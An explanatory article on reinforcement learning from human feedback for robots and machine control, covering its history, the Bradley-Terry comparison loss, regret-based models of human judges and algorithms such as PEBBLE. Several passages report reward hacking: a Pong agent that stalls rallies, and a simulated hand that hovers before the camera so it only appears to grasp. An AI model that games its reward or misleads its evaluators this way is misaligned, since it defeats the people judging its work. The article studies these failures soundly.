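# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for machine control and operator skill

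## How learning from comparisons works and where it came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a machine to do something that nobody can write a formula for. A person watches two attempts at a task and picks the better one. From hundreds or thousands of these choices, a program builds a working estimate of what the person wants, and the machine practises the task using that estimate to score its attempts. The method is famous for its part in training chatbots, but the early work was on robots, nearly all of them simulated. Engineers have since applied it to robots again, and to aircraft, vehicles and industrial plant.

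Learning from comparisons is attractive partly because it might let machines learn from the judgement of expert operators. A good pilot can often see at once that a manoeuvre was clumsy without being able to say what rule it broke. If choosing between two flights is enough to convey that judgement, a machine could learn from it without anyone having to state the rule.

### A one-legged robot

Hopper is a simulated robot that researchers use as a standard test. It is a single leg with three motorised joints. Many times a second, a program reads its height, joint angles and speeds (the state) and sets the torque at each joint (the action). The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and today it is usually a neural network. A trajectory is the full record of states and actions in one attempt, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory.

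Ordinary reinforcement learning also needs a reward, which is a score for each time step. If the goal is for Hopper to travel to the right, the reward can be its speed in that direction. The return is the sum of the rewards over a segment or a trajectory. The learning algorithm tries variations on the policy and keeps those that raise the return.

This works well when the reward is easy to write, but a reward for making Hopper do a backflip is hard to write. Hopper may just jump if it is rewarded for height, or topple over and roll if it is rewarded for backward rotation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem for a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear which.

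### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave the method the form that most later work follows.

1. The policy runs and produces trajectories. At the start it acts at random, so Hopper mostly falls over.
2. The program cuts pairs of segments out of these trajectories and shows each pair to a judge as two video clips, one to two seconds long. The judge answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The program discards the last kind of answer.
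3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict a reward for any state and action. Training adjusts it until its scores agree with the judge's answers as far as possible.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, with the predicted reward in the place where a formula would normally go.

Then the improved policy produces new trajectories and the judge compares those, though in practice the steps run at the same time. The repetition is important. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the reward model was trained only on clumsy early behaviour and captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally repeated endlessly. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well on the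 reward but fails at what the reward should measure.

The program also has to choose which pairs are worth asking a person to compare. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the judge's answers, then showed the judge the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most. They call this method a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

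### Turning choices into scores

The judge never gives a number, and the reward model has to produce one. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Write R(A) and R(B) for the returns that the reward model assigns to segments A and B. The model assumes that

P(judge prefers A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

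Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

Say the reward model gives A a return of 3 and B a return of 2. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model expects the judge to choose A roughly three times in four. Training then compares this forecast with the real answer by means of a loss:

loss = −(m × log P(judge prefers A) + (1 − m) × log P(judge prefers B))

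Here m is 1 if the judge chose A, 0 if the judge chose B and one half for a tie. If the judge chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the judge chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and the correction to the two returns is about 2.7 times as large. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss over all the comparisons so far.

The formula uses only the difference between returns, so returns of 103 and 102 give the same 0.73 and the scores have no natural zero. Their spread does matter, because returns of 30 and 20 would make the model almost certain of the answer. No human judge is that reliable, since people sometimes press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is a coin toss, which lowers 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every forecast at 0.95. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft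 Handling Behaviour*, instead divide the difference in returns by a "temperature". At a temperature of 2 the same pair of segments gets 0.62, and at zero the judge always picks the higher return.

Continuous motion is also hard to learn from because a clip of Hopper or a similar task covers 15 to 60 time steps, and the judge gives one answer for the whole clip. The reward model can't tell from that answer whether the judge liked the take-off or the landing. It has to infer this from many pairs, as some states keep appearing in the winning clips and others in the losing ones. The formula also assumes that people add up reward over the clip and don't care when the good part came. This assumption is convenient, but a rival account holds that people judge by regret, meaning how far each action fell short of the best one available.

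### Before language models

The method existed for several years before it was used on language models, but it "gained prominence due to its success in fine-tuning language models", according to Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*.

In 2011 Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, wanted to train swarms of small robots. An expert usually doesn't know how each robot in a swarm should move and can't demonstrate it, but she can see which of two attempts went better. So their robot demonstrated a policy, the expert ranked it against earlier ones, and the robot used the ranking to choose what to demonstrate next. In a simulated maze, a robot with eight short-range infrared sensors reached the goal after showing the expert 39 policies on average. It needed 140 when it didn't use an estimate learned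 from the rankings to filter out hopeless candidates. The expert was also simulated, by a program that preferred whichever policy got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The experiment therefore showed that the method reduced the number of rankings needed, but couldn't show whether a person would have ranked the policies as consistently.

A second group, which included Johannes Fürnkranz, ranked single actions. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng et al. (2011) trained a model to rank the actions available to a machine in each state, using trial runs that began with each action. The rankings came from a known reward, with no expert involved.

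The next year brought two attempts to ask fewer questions. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had the program choose the demonstration with the highest expected gain. A couple of dozen rankings were then enough to learn a competent policy on two simulated problems, driving an underpowered car out of a valley and scheduling cancer treatment. Medical problems like this show why a designer might want to avoid numerical rewards. One earlier formulation assigned a reward of −60 to the patient's death only because the algorithm needed a number.

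Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also from 2012, replaced whole attempts with short clips, arguing that people can take in a clip more easily. Both clips in a pair began from the same state. On the car problem, 50 well-chosen questions did as well as more than 500 random ones, but on a bicycle-balancing task the choice of questions made hardly any difference. The expert was again a program, which already had a good policy and picked whichever clip looked more like it.

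By 2013, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had tried the method on hardware. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, they used the e-puck, a small wheeled robot, with a human expert stating the preferences. All of this work was modest in scale, with few moving parts and simple reward models that were weighted sums of features.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks and to machines with dozens of degrees of freedom, and had real people make the comparisons. Most were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, received a sentence or two of instructions per task, and took three to five seconds to judge each pair. Because people compared clips instead of whole trajectories, the study collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, with less than ten times the human effort.

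The first tests used eight simulated machines: Hopper, a two-legged walker, a swimmer, a running "cheetah", a four-legged "ant", a reaching arm and two pendulums. Each has a standard reward formula, which the researchers hid from the learner and used to score the results. They compared learning from 700 human answers per task with learning from 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a synthetic judge, a program that consults the hidden formula, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the formula itself.

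With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, it slightly outperformed it, perhaps because the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to success later. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, except on the ant task, where they were clearly better. This was apparently because people were instructed to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which helped it learn to walk.

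Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. Training on people's answers often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer answers from a synthetic judge. In Qbert, the player trained by humans never got past the first level, possibly because short clips are confusing to watch. In the driving game Enduro, the player trained by humans did better than the standard algorithm trained on the true score. A beginner almost never overtakes a car by accident, so the score rarely gives it anything to learn from, but people gave credit for getting close.

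Hopper's backflip belongs to a separate group of tests with no hidden formula. The simulated robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. It practiced for about 70 hours, simulated at faster than real time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a two-hour attempt to write the reward by hand, using a formula that multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends on height, joint power and backward speed. This formula also produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one. The researchers also taught the cheetah to run on one leg with 800 comparisons, and an Enduro car to stay level with the traffic with about 1,300.

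The headline numbers are weaker evidence about expert skill than they appear. On the eight machines, the contractors worked from written rules. For the walker, the rule was to compare how far the robot's centre moved to the right and then, if that was close, how high it was. These runs show that comparisons can train a machine to follow a rule that someone has already put into words. The backflip comes closer to testing skill that nobody has put into words, but the researchers judged it themselves, and recognising a backflip doesn't require a gymnast's expertise. Each human result on the standard tasks also comes from a single training run, while the simulated-robot results for the synthetic judge are averages of five.

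The case for the method is stronger on cost. For Atari, the researchers estimated that computing cost about $25 per run and 5,000 human answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. A person had to look at less than 1% of what the machine did.

People who judge machines on a screen can be misled by the camera angle. In the same project, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping. OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick lines in the scene to help the judges see depth.

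### Into text and back

Two years later, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, applied the same loop to a language model with 774 million parameters. Summarising took 60,000 human labels, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from its source because the labellers liked that. In 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected more data and supervised the labellers more closely for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on comparisons, beat one with 12 billion that had only learned to imitate human summaries. In 2022, OpenAI used the same approach to make its GPT-3 model follow written instructions, with 40 contractors doing the labelling.

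OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* follows the same steps as the Hopper work, but its problem is easier in some ways. The model writes one summary and receives one reward for it, so there is no need to divide a judgement among sixty time steps. Training also starts from a model that can already write, whereas Hopper starts by falling over. A penalty keeps the model from straying too far from that starting point. The judges' habits still influenced the results. The labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models drifted to the maximum length. Optimising hard enough against the reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

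By the time researchers such as Bewley and colleagues returned to controlling machines, in their case simulated fast jets, the procedure was well tested and there was a new reason to use it.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The motive has roots in philosophy. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a familiar face among a million without being able to say how. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* places the remark within his argument that science is not value-free and that hunches and informed guesses have a proper role in it. Tacit skill, in this sense, is an ability that a person can use or recognise but cannot fully state as rules.

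"Exercise or recognise" covers two different abilities. Some of the examples in *tacit knowledge* (2020), such as riding a bicycle and playing the piano, are performances. Others, such as diagnosing a patient at a glance and telling the sex of newly hatched chicks, are acts of recognition. A person can have one ability without the other. A retired coach may spot a fault in a dive that she could no longer perform, and many people who ride bicycles well would be poor judges of anyone else's riding.

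Comparisons require an expert only to recognize good performance. Bewley and colleagues hope that "experts know good handling when they see it", even if they can't always say why. They acknowledge that a real expert's knowledge is partly explicit, but they deliberately treat all of it as tacit to see how far comparisons alone can go. If they are right, the expert gives the machine a standard of good performance, which the machine still has to learn to meet by trial and error, as Hopper did in its 70 simulated hours.

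Other kinds of feedback require different things from the operator. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task for the machine to copy, so it needs someone who can do the task with the machine's own body and controls. In an intervention, a person takes over to correct the machine. This shows what to do when things are going wrong, but someone has to watch and stay ready. A numerical rating measures how good one attempt was, provided the judge uses the same scale for every clip. A comparison requires less from the operator than any of these, but it also provides less information, since it doesn't show how much better the preferred attempt was or why.

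Training can also combine demonstrations with comparisons. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) starts the policy from demonstrations and then improves it with comparisons. The demonstrations help because a policy that explores at random produces similar clips, and a judge's choice between them gives little information.

The standard reward formulas for the simulated robots penalise large torques, but in 2017 Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a person watching a video can't see torque. A driver or pilot who works partly by feel, through the controls and the seat, would also be missing information when judging from a screen.

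## Theory: what a comparison of two motions reveals

The same comparison formula can be used to train a chatbot and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A person judging a chatbot reads a complete answer, but a clip of Hopper may end in mid-stride. The person then has to judge the motion without seeing its outcome, and researchers disagree about how people do that.

### One answer or many steps

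When a person compares two answers from a language model, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is one action, and the task ends after one step. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that ChatGPT's training treats even a conversation as a series of separate one-step problems. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which looks more like a motion, but the next state is just the text so far plus the new token, so there is no uncertainty about it. The reward is also zero until the last token, when the full answer gets its score.

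Comparisons are usually harder to analyze in machine control than in text generation. The same torque can move a leg differently depending on the ground, the wind or the wear in a joint. Torque can also take any value in a range, whereas a token comes from a fixed list. Each time step has its own reward. Segments usually start and stop mid-task, so the two being compared may begin in quite different situations.

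The penalty that keeps a language model close to its pretrained version is also hard to apply to robots, because a robot often has no competent policy to stay near. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) trained simulated robots from random starting policies, where such a penalty would have rewarded random movement. They limited how far each update could move the policy from the version that had produced the latest segments. They also tried a penalty for moving away from that version, and it worked no better than the limit.

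### Summed reward and regret

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people judge segments by regret, or how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour, and not by adding up the reward inside each segment, as is usually assumed.

Regret depends on the value of a state, which is the expected return from that state onward if the machine acts as well as possible. A state just before the goal has a high value and a state just before a crash has a low one, although the machine hasn't yet gained or lost anything in either.

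Take two segments that begin in the same state. Segment A earns a reward of 2 and ends in a state worth 10. Segment B earns 3 and ends in a state worth 4. A judge who adds up the reward prefers B, by 3 to 2. A judge who also considers where each segment leads compares 2 + 10 = 12 with 3 + 4 = 7 and prefers A. When every action has a certain result, the formula is

regret = value of start state − (reward earned + value of end state)

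If the start state is worth 12, A has a regret of 0, because nothing could have gone better, and B has a regret of 5. Regret then replaces return in the Bradley-Terry model, with the sign reversed because less regret is better:

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

This gives A a 99% chance of being chosen. Summed reward gives it 27%.

The value of the start state cancels here because A and B share it, but it matters when segments start in different places. Knox and colleagues describe two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. The other started on the verge of crashing and escaped with only a scrape. Summed reward favours the car heading for a crash, because the other car lost points for the scrape. Regret favours the car that escaped, because it did as well as it could from a bad start.

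### Good decisions and good luck

If actions have uncertain results, the regret of one step is V(s) − Q(s, a), where V(s) is the value of the state and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a there and acting perfectly from then on. Both are averages over possible outcomes, so regret doesn't depend on luck. For example, buying a lottery ticket has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins.

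People may not judge this way. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, separate regret from change in expected return, which is the reward earned plus the value of the end state, minus the value of the start state, with luck included. The two are identical when results are certain. In their example of a random task, a delivery van can enter a tunnel and come out at any of several places, one of which has a sheep on it and loses the van 50 points. A van that takes the tunnel and comes out well scores better on change in expected return, while a van that made better decisions but ended up in a worse place scores better on regret. Similarly, a pilot who flies a good approach in gusty wind but lands hard would score better on regret than on change in expected return.

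Luck also makes it hard to reuse methods developed for text. A direct preference method, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It scores each action by how much more likely the policy now makes it than the pretrained model did. In a deterministic task, where each action has only one possible result, these scores add up over a trajectory to the total reward minus the value of the start state. Two answers to the same prompt share a start state, so that value cancels and leaves the difference in total reward. When results are uncertain, the scores no longer add up this way, because the rewards include luck, which the scores leave out. Assmus and colleagues therefore describe DPO and a related method as suited only to deterministic tasks, and to complete trajectories that begin in the same state. Contrastive preference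 learning, a direct method built on regret, avoids the problem of luck by assuming that judges disregard it too.

### How well each account fits people

Knox and colleagues tested the two original accounts with a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and each move loses a point or two. People recruited online learned the rules, played the game and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments each. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

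Regret predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for summed reward. Giving both answers equal probability would score 0.69. A loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving each answer people chose a probability of about 0.57, so neither account predicts individual choices well. Regret led to a near-perfect policy more often when training used fewer than a hundred comparisons, but with several hundred, both always did.

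Regret and change in expected return were indistinguishable in the game because the result of every move was certain. The players had also just been taught how it was scored. Using regret depends on judges being able to recognise the best behaviour when they see it, and Knox and colleagues accept that people with little expertise will be less able to do this.

That assumption makes expert operators especially important, because much of what they know is how situations tend to develop, for example that a slight wobble is about to become a large one. This is knowledge about the value of states. If experts judge by regret, their comparisons contain that knowledge even when the experts can't put it into words. A program that assumes summed reward will still learn some of it, but as reward for something that happened inside the clip.

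### What unlimited comparisons would settle

Suppose a judge prefers the segment with less regret, with or without random slips, and compares every pair of segments of a given length infinitely often. Suppose also that the learner can represent any reward and assumes the judge chooses this way. Knox and colleagues prove that the learned reward then has the same set of best policies as the judge's own. The proof works because a segment of perfect behaviour has zero regret and every other segment has more. The perfect segments therefore rank highest, which shows the best actions in each state.

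Summed reward has no such guarantee, even if the judge does add up reward. In one of their counterexamples, a machine can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. If the win were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the machine should play safe. A consistent judge gives the same answers in both cases, preferring the win to safety and safety to the loss. A judge who sometimes slips would reveal more, because slips are more common when two options are close, and their frequency shows the size of the gap.

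Another counterexample involves the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts the later it arrives. Changing the discount factor can change the best policy. But if each segment is only one step long, as in most training of language models, a model that predicts preferences from summed reward makes the same predictions whatever the discount factor is.

These proofs assume perfect data, which no project has. The most troublesome one for practical work on machines concerns tasks that can end early.

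### The constant that comparisons can't detect

In a hypothetical task, a drone loses 1 point at every time step and gains 10 for landing. It can land at step 5 at the earliest, and the flight stops at step 20 even if the drone has not landed. A reward model trained on four-step segments learns the correct rewards, except that it adds 3 points to every step.

| | True reward | With 3 added to every step |
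|---|---|---|
| Four-step segment that ends in a landing | 6 | 18 |
| Four-step segment of hovering | −4 | 8 |
| Difference between the segments | 10 | 10 |
| Whole flight, landing at step 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Whole flight, landing at step 20 | −10 | 50 |

The difference between the segments is still 10, so the reward model makes the same predictions and has the same loss as a correct one. More comparisons of this kind won't expose the error. But the drone now scores highest by hovering until the last moment and then landing.

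Adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds c × k to the total for a segment of k steps. This cancels when the two segments have the same length, but not when whole attempts differ in length. Knox and colleagues give a stark example in which the machine loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the −1 becomes +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. In their own experiments, this problem made learning from summed reward fail badly until they found a workaround.

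The constant is harmless when every attempt lasts equally long, since it adds the same amount to every total. Each answer to a prompt counts as one step, so the problem mostly does not affect language models. Robotics researchers often fix the length of each attempt to avoid it, but a landing, grasp or crash ends a real task early.

The workaround is to extend each attempt past its end with steps whose reward is fixed at zero. If the drone lands after two steps, the segment then has two real steps and two empty ones. The error adds 6 points to this segment and 12 to a segment of hovering, so comparisons can reveal the error. In the 2023 tests by Knox and colleagues on 30 small grid worlds, this moved the learned scores closer to the right level but did not fully correct them.

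Fixed-length segments cause another problem in simulation, which Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) mention in a footnote in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. If the only reward is a constant penalty per step, all segments of the same length have the same total, so a synthetic judge that adds up reward can only rate them equal.

Adding 3 to every step does change the answers of a judge who follows regret, because it changes which behaviour is best. Under the true reward, landing at step 5 has a regret of 0. With the added 3, it has a regret of 30, because the drone scored 20 and could have scored 50.

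### Assuming the wrong account

Most programs assume that people compare two motions by summed reward, but people's preferences seem to be closer to regret. Knox and colleagues (2023) showed that the function such a program treats as reward is an estimate of negative regret, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for all others.

This does surprisingly little damage. If the estimate is exact, a policy that maximises the total is also best under the judge's true reward. Learning is also faster, because the score at each step already shows whether the action was right. They suggest that this is why the standard method works so well even though it describes people poorly.

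If errors in the estimate make some scores slightly too high, the machine may find a loop that returns to its starting state with a positive total, and it can then repeat that loop forever instead of finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, the machine has an incentive to end the task as soon as possible. Knox and colleagues compared maximizing the total score with choosing the highest-scoring action in each state. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75. The comparisons of motions used for training all came from a program that followed regret exactly.

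### What future does the judge imagine?

Regret supposes that the judge pictures perfect behaviour after the clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy drop this requirement in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). In their account the judge adds the reward earned so far to a personal estimate of what the end state is worth, and the estimate may be wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same formula:

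P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−((reward in A + estimated value of A's end) − (reward in B + estimated value of B's end))))

In the earlier example, a judge who knows that A's end state is worth 10 prefers A. A judge with the same goals who believes it is worth only 3 scores A at 5 and B at 7, and so prefers B. Marklund and Van Roy show that a learner can work out the judge's goals whatever the judge believes.

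Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that judges have a particular machine in mind when they compare motions. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a judge who prefers it may be teaching an imperfect car to drive off the edge. They prove that if the judge misestimates the value of one action in one state by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, this limit is a hundred times the error. The proof assumes single-step segments and a judge who always chooses the segment they believe is better. It also assumes a policy that stores a separate choice for each state and fits every comparison, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

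Their simulation on a grid with cliffs partly supports the idea. The machine moved at random some of the time, and a synthetic judge held various beliefs about how often. When half the moves were random, a judge who knew this produced an average return of −7.36, against −8.45 for a judge who expected no random moves. But when a tenth of the moves were random, the judge who expected none did better, with 3.11 against 1.47.

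They also tested whether people's expectations of a car affect which driving they prefer. Participants watched a simulated car either drive well or crash, then compared other clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Those who had seen the crash leaned more towards caution (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video beforehand. Both groups compared the same kind of clips and differed only in their expectations. An operator who distrusts a machine may likewise mark down a bold manoeuvre that she would admire in a colleague.

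The idea that judges look ahead has since spread to research on language models. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people assess an unfinished chain of reasoning by imagining where it will lead. If so, training on long reasoning or conversations would raise some of the same questions as training on motion.

The instructions can also shift the judge's standard. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people's choices followed regret or summed reward more closely when they saw that figure for each segment or learned to calculate it. Training in regret didn't carry over to a second game, possibly because it had tired people out. Rewording the question helped only in some cases.

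Which of two motions a person prefers can depend on the question asked. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a learned maze simulator that produces two imagined runs. One reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while the other takes seven. A person may choose the shortcut when asked which run is better at the task, but reject it when asked which is more realistic. Answers about realism can train the simulator using the same comparison loss, with each run's return replaced by the probability the simulator assigns to that run.

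### Which moment earned the answer

Even when everyone agrees on what the judge is comparing, the program still has to infer a reward for each time step from one comparison of whole segments. If a three-step segment has a return of 3, its rewards could be 3, 0 and 0, or 1, 1 and 1, or 0, 0 and 3. The Bradley-Terry model gives all of these the same loss.

Training spreads credit evenly across the steps of a segment. Suppose the reward model gave the winning segment a 73% chance of winning. The correction pushes up the predicted reward at every step of the winner with a strength of 0.27, and pushes it down equally at every step of the loser. A clumsy moment in the winning segment therefore gets as much credit as a skillful one. Other comparisons can correct this only if the two moments don't always appear together. If Hopper's good take-offs always come with good landings, no number of comparisons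 will show which of them the judge cares about.

The standard reward model makes this harder. As Metcalf and colleagues observe, it scores each step in isolation, so it has no built-in information about what an action leads to. They also train the model to predict the next state, which needs no judge. Actions with similar results then tend to get similar scores, so a comparison involving one of them also helps the model score the others.

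Shorter segments make it easier to locate the moment that shaped a judge's preference, but the judge has to guess more of the outcome. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead uses whole trajectories, which makes it harder to assign credit to particular moments. Its synthetic judge adds up reward, which doesn't match how people judge short segments but is more defensible for complete attempts.

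Assmus and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula. In their account, the judge combines the reward so far with a rough estimate of how the current policy will do afterwards. If the judge watches N time steps in total, in segments of length L, then with probability 1 − δ the error in estimating the policy's worth is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L × log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

Here δ is the chance that the bound fails, and ν is the largest mistake the judge makes about the future. The first term grows with L because longer segments mean fewer of them. The second term shrinks because the judge has less of the future to guess. With γ at 0.99, going from 5 steps to 50 roughly triples the first term and cuts the second by about a third. The best length is somewhere in between, and it rises as the judge watches more.

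They also prove that comparing segments improves the policy in the same direction as the full return would, if the segments come from the current policy and the judge's estimates of the future are correct. But their method requires knowing how often a judge would prefer each segment, which one answer can't show. In the robot simulations, a program answered every question 50 times.

### Judgements that depend on the past

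*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) models how the past affects a person's judgement, whereas regret concerns the future. The standard reward model uses only the current state and action, but a person watches a clip in order, and early events can affect how they judge later ones. People also give extra weight to striking moments. A crane operator's sharp correction looks skilful if a gust set the load swinging and clumsy if the operator caused the swing, even though the load's position and speed may be identical in both cases.

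Their reward model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It gives a segment the score

w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + w_k × r_k

The reward r at each step can depend on everything in the segment up to that point. The weight w can depend on the whole segment, including later steps, so a near miss at the end can make an earlier mistake count for more. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current state and action, the formula becomes the ordinary sum of rewards.

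Experiments by Kim and colleagues support this account. They trained three kinds of reward model on the same human comparisons and used each to train simulated robots from recorded data. On four maze tasks, the average score was 49 with the transformer, 20 with the standard model and 59 with the task's true reward. On walking and hopping, the scores were 84, 62 and 84. On tasks with a robot arm, the transformer's lead over the standard model shrank to 75 against 73. The third model, an older kind of network that also takes history into account, scored 24 on the mazes and did worse than the standard model on the arm. Access to the past therefore can't explain the gains by itself, and the weights or the network's design must have contributed.

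Better policies also don't prove that people weigh moments as the transformer does. A more flexible model can fit the same answer in more ways, which makes credit harder to assign unless there are enough comparisons to rule some of them out. The policy may need a memory too. If its only inputs are the load's position and speed, it can't distinguish the crane operator's two situations, however well the reward model does.

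## Simulation with a program as judge: the main algorithms

In most experiments on learning from comparisons, no person compares anything. A synthetic judge answers from a reward formula that the learner never sees.

Researchers use a program as judge mainly because human judging takes too long. The contractors who judged Hopper in 2017 took three to five seconds per pair. At that speed, a person needs about an hour and a half for 1,400 comparisons, and more than 45 hours to test one method ten times on each of three machines. A program judges each pair instantly and always judges the same pair the same way, so other researchers can repeat the experiment. Its reward formula also lets researchers measure how much true reward the trained policy earns.

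Most of the algorithms developed this way fall into two families. Reward-model methods fit a reward to the comparisons and then improve the policy by trial and error, as Christiano and colleagues did. Direct preference methods train the policy on the comparisons without fitting a reward first.

### PEBBLE

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) designed PEBBLE, the best-known reward-model method since 2017, to need fewer answers. The 2017 algorithm learned only from the policy's latest attempts. This protected it from changes in the reward model, but it discarded each attempt after one use, whereas PEBBLE keeps them all.

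1. Before the judge answers any questions, the machine explores. It earns a temporary reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, equal to the logarithm of the distance to the k-th nearest state in its memory. Without this step, the first questions would be about random twitching.
2. The program chooses pairs of segments and the judge compares them. Three reward models learn from the answers, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
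3. The program goes back through its memory and recalculates the reward of every stored step. The old states and actions are still a correct record of what the machine did, but their rewards came from an earlier reward model and are out of date.
4. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that can learn from stored experience, improves the policy. The program then returns to step 2.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on a simulated running cheetah, two-legged walker and four-legged robot. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, it performed as well as soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. They also updated the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm. With up to 2,100 comparisons, that version still fell short of the same algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE again matched training on the true reward in six MetaWorld tasks for a simulated robot arm.

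In tests on the four-legged robot, recalculating the stored rewards helped a great deal, and exploring first helped further. Exploration also improved the 2017 method on two of the three machines. Asking about single time steps worked less well than asking about longer segments, probably because a longer segment gives the reward model more context.

The researchers also acted as judges. They taught Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons, where the 2017 study had used 900, and taught the four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. However, they knew the algorithm well, which may have reduced the number of comparisons they needed.

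Later methods have built on PEBBLE. Long tasks are difficult because they contain thousands of small movements. In *Skill Preferences* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2021), a simulated kitchen robot first learned "skills", or short sequences of actions, from 601 expert recordings and 601 random ones. A synthetic judge marked 120 recordings as purposeful or random, so that the robot would learn mainly from the purposeful ones. The judge then compared longer stretches of behaviour made up of these skills. The six tasks, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle, required up to three steps in a row. The robot learned most of them, but a version based on PEBBLE that worked with single actions did not.

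### Which pairs to ask about

PEBBLE can select pairs of segments for comparison in three ways: at random, by where its three reward models disagree most, or by where the predicted chance of preferring either segment is closest to one half. On the four-legged robot, both selective methods beat random choice, but on the walker and the cheetah they made no difference. Earlier studies had found the same pattern. This is odd, because a comparison with an uncertain answer ought to give the reward model more information than one with an obvious answer.

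One explanation, from *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is that the reward model may be most uncertain about things the machine no longer does. If a robot is learning to grasp blocks, an answer about an unrelated behaviour from its early exploration may improve the reward model overall but won't help with grasping.

They demonstrated this with a point that moves around a square and has to reach a goal quickly. Whether PEBBLE chose segments at random or by disagreement, most of them lay outside the area that the current policy visited. When the segments came from the most recent attempts instead, the point learned much faster. The learned reward discouraged detours more strongly, though it was not an accurate copy of the true one.

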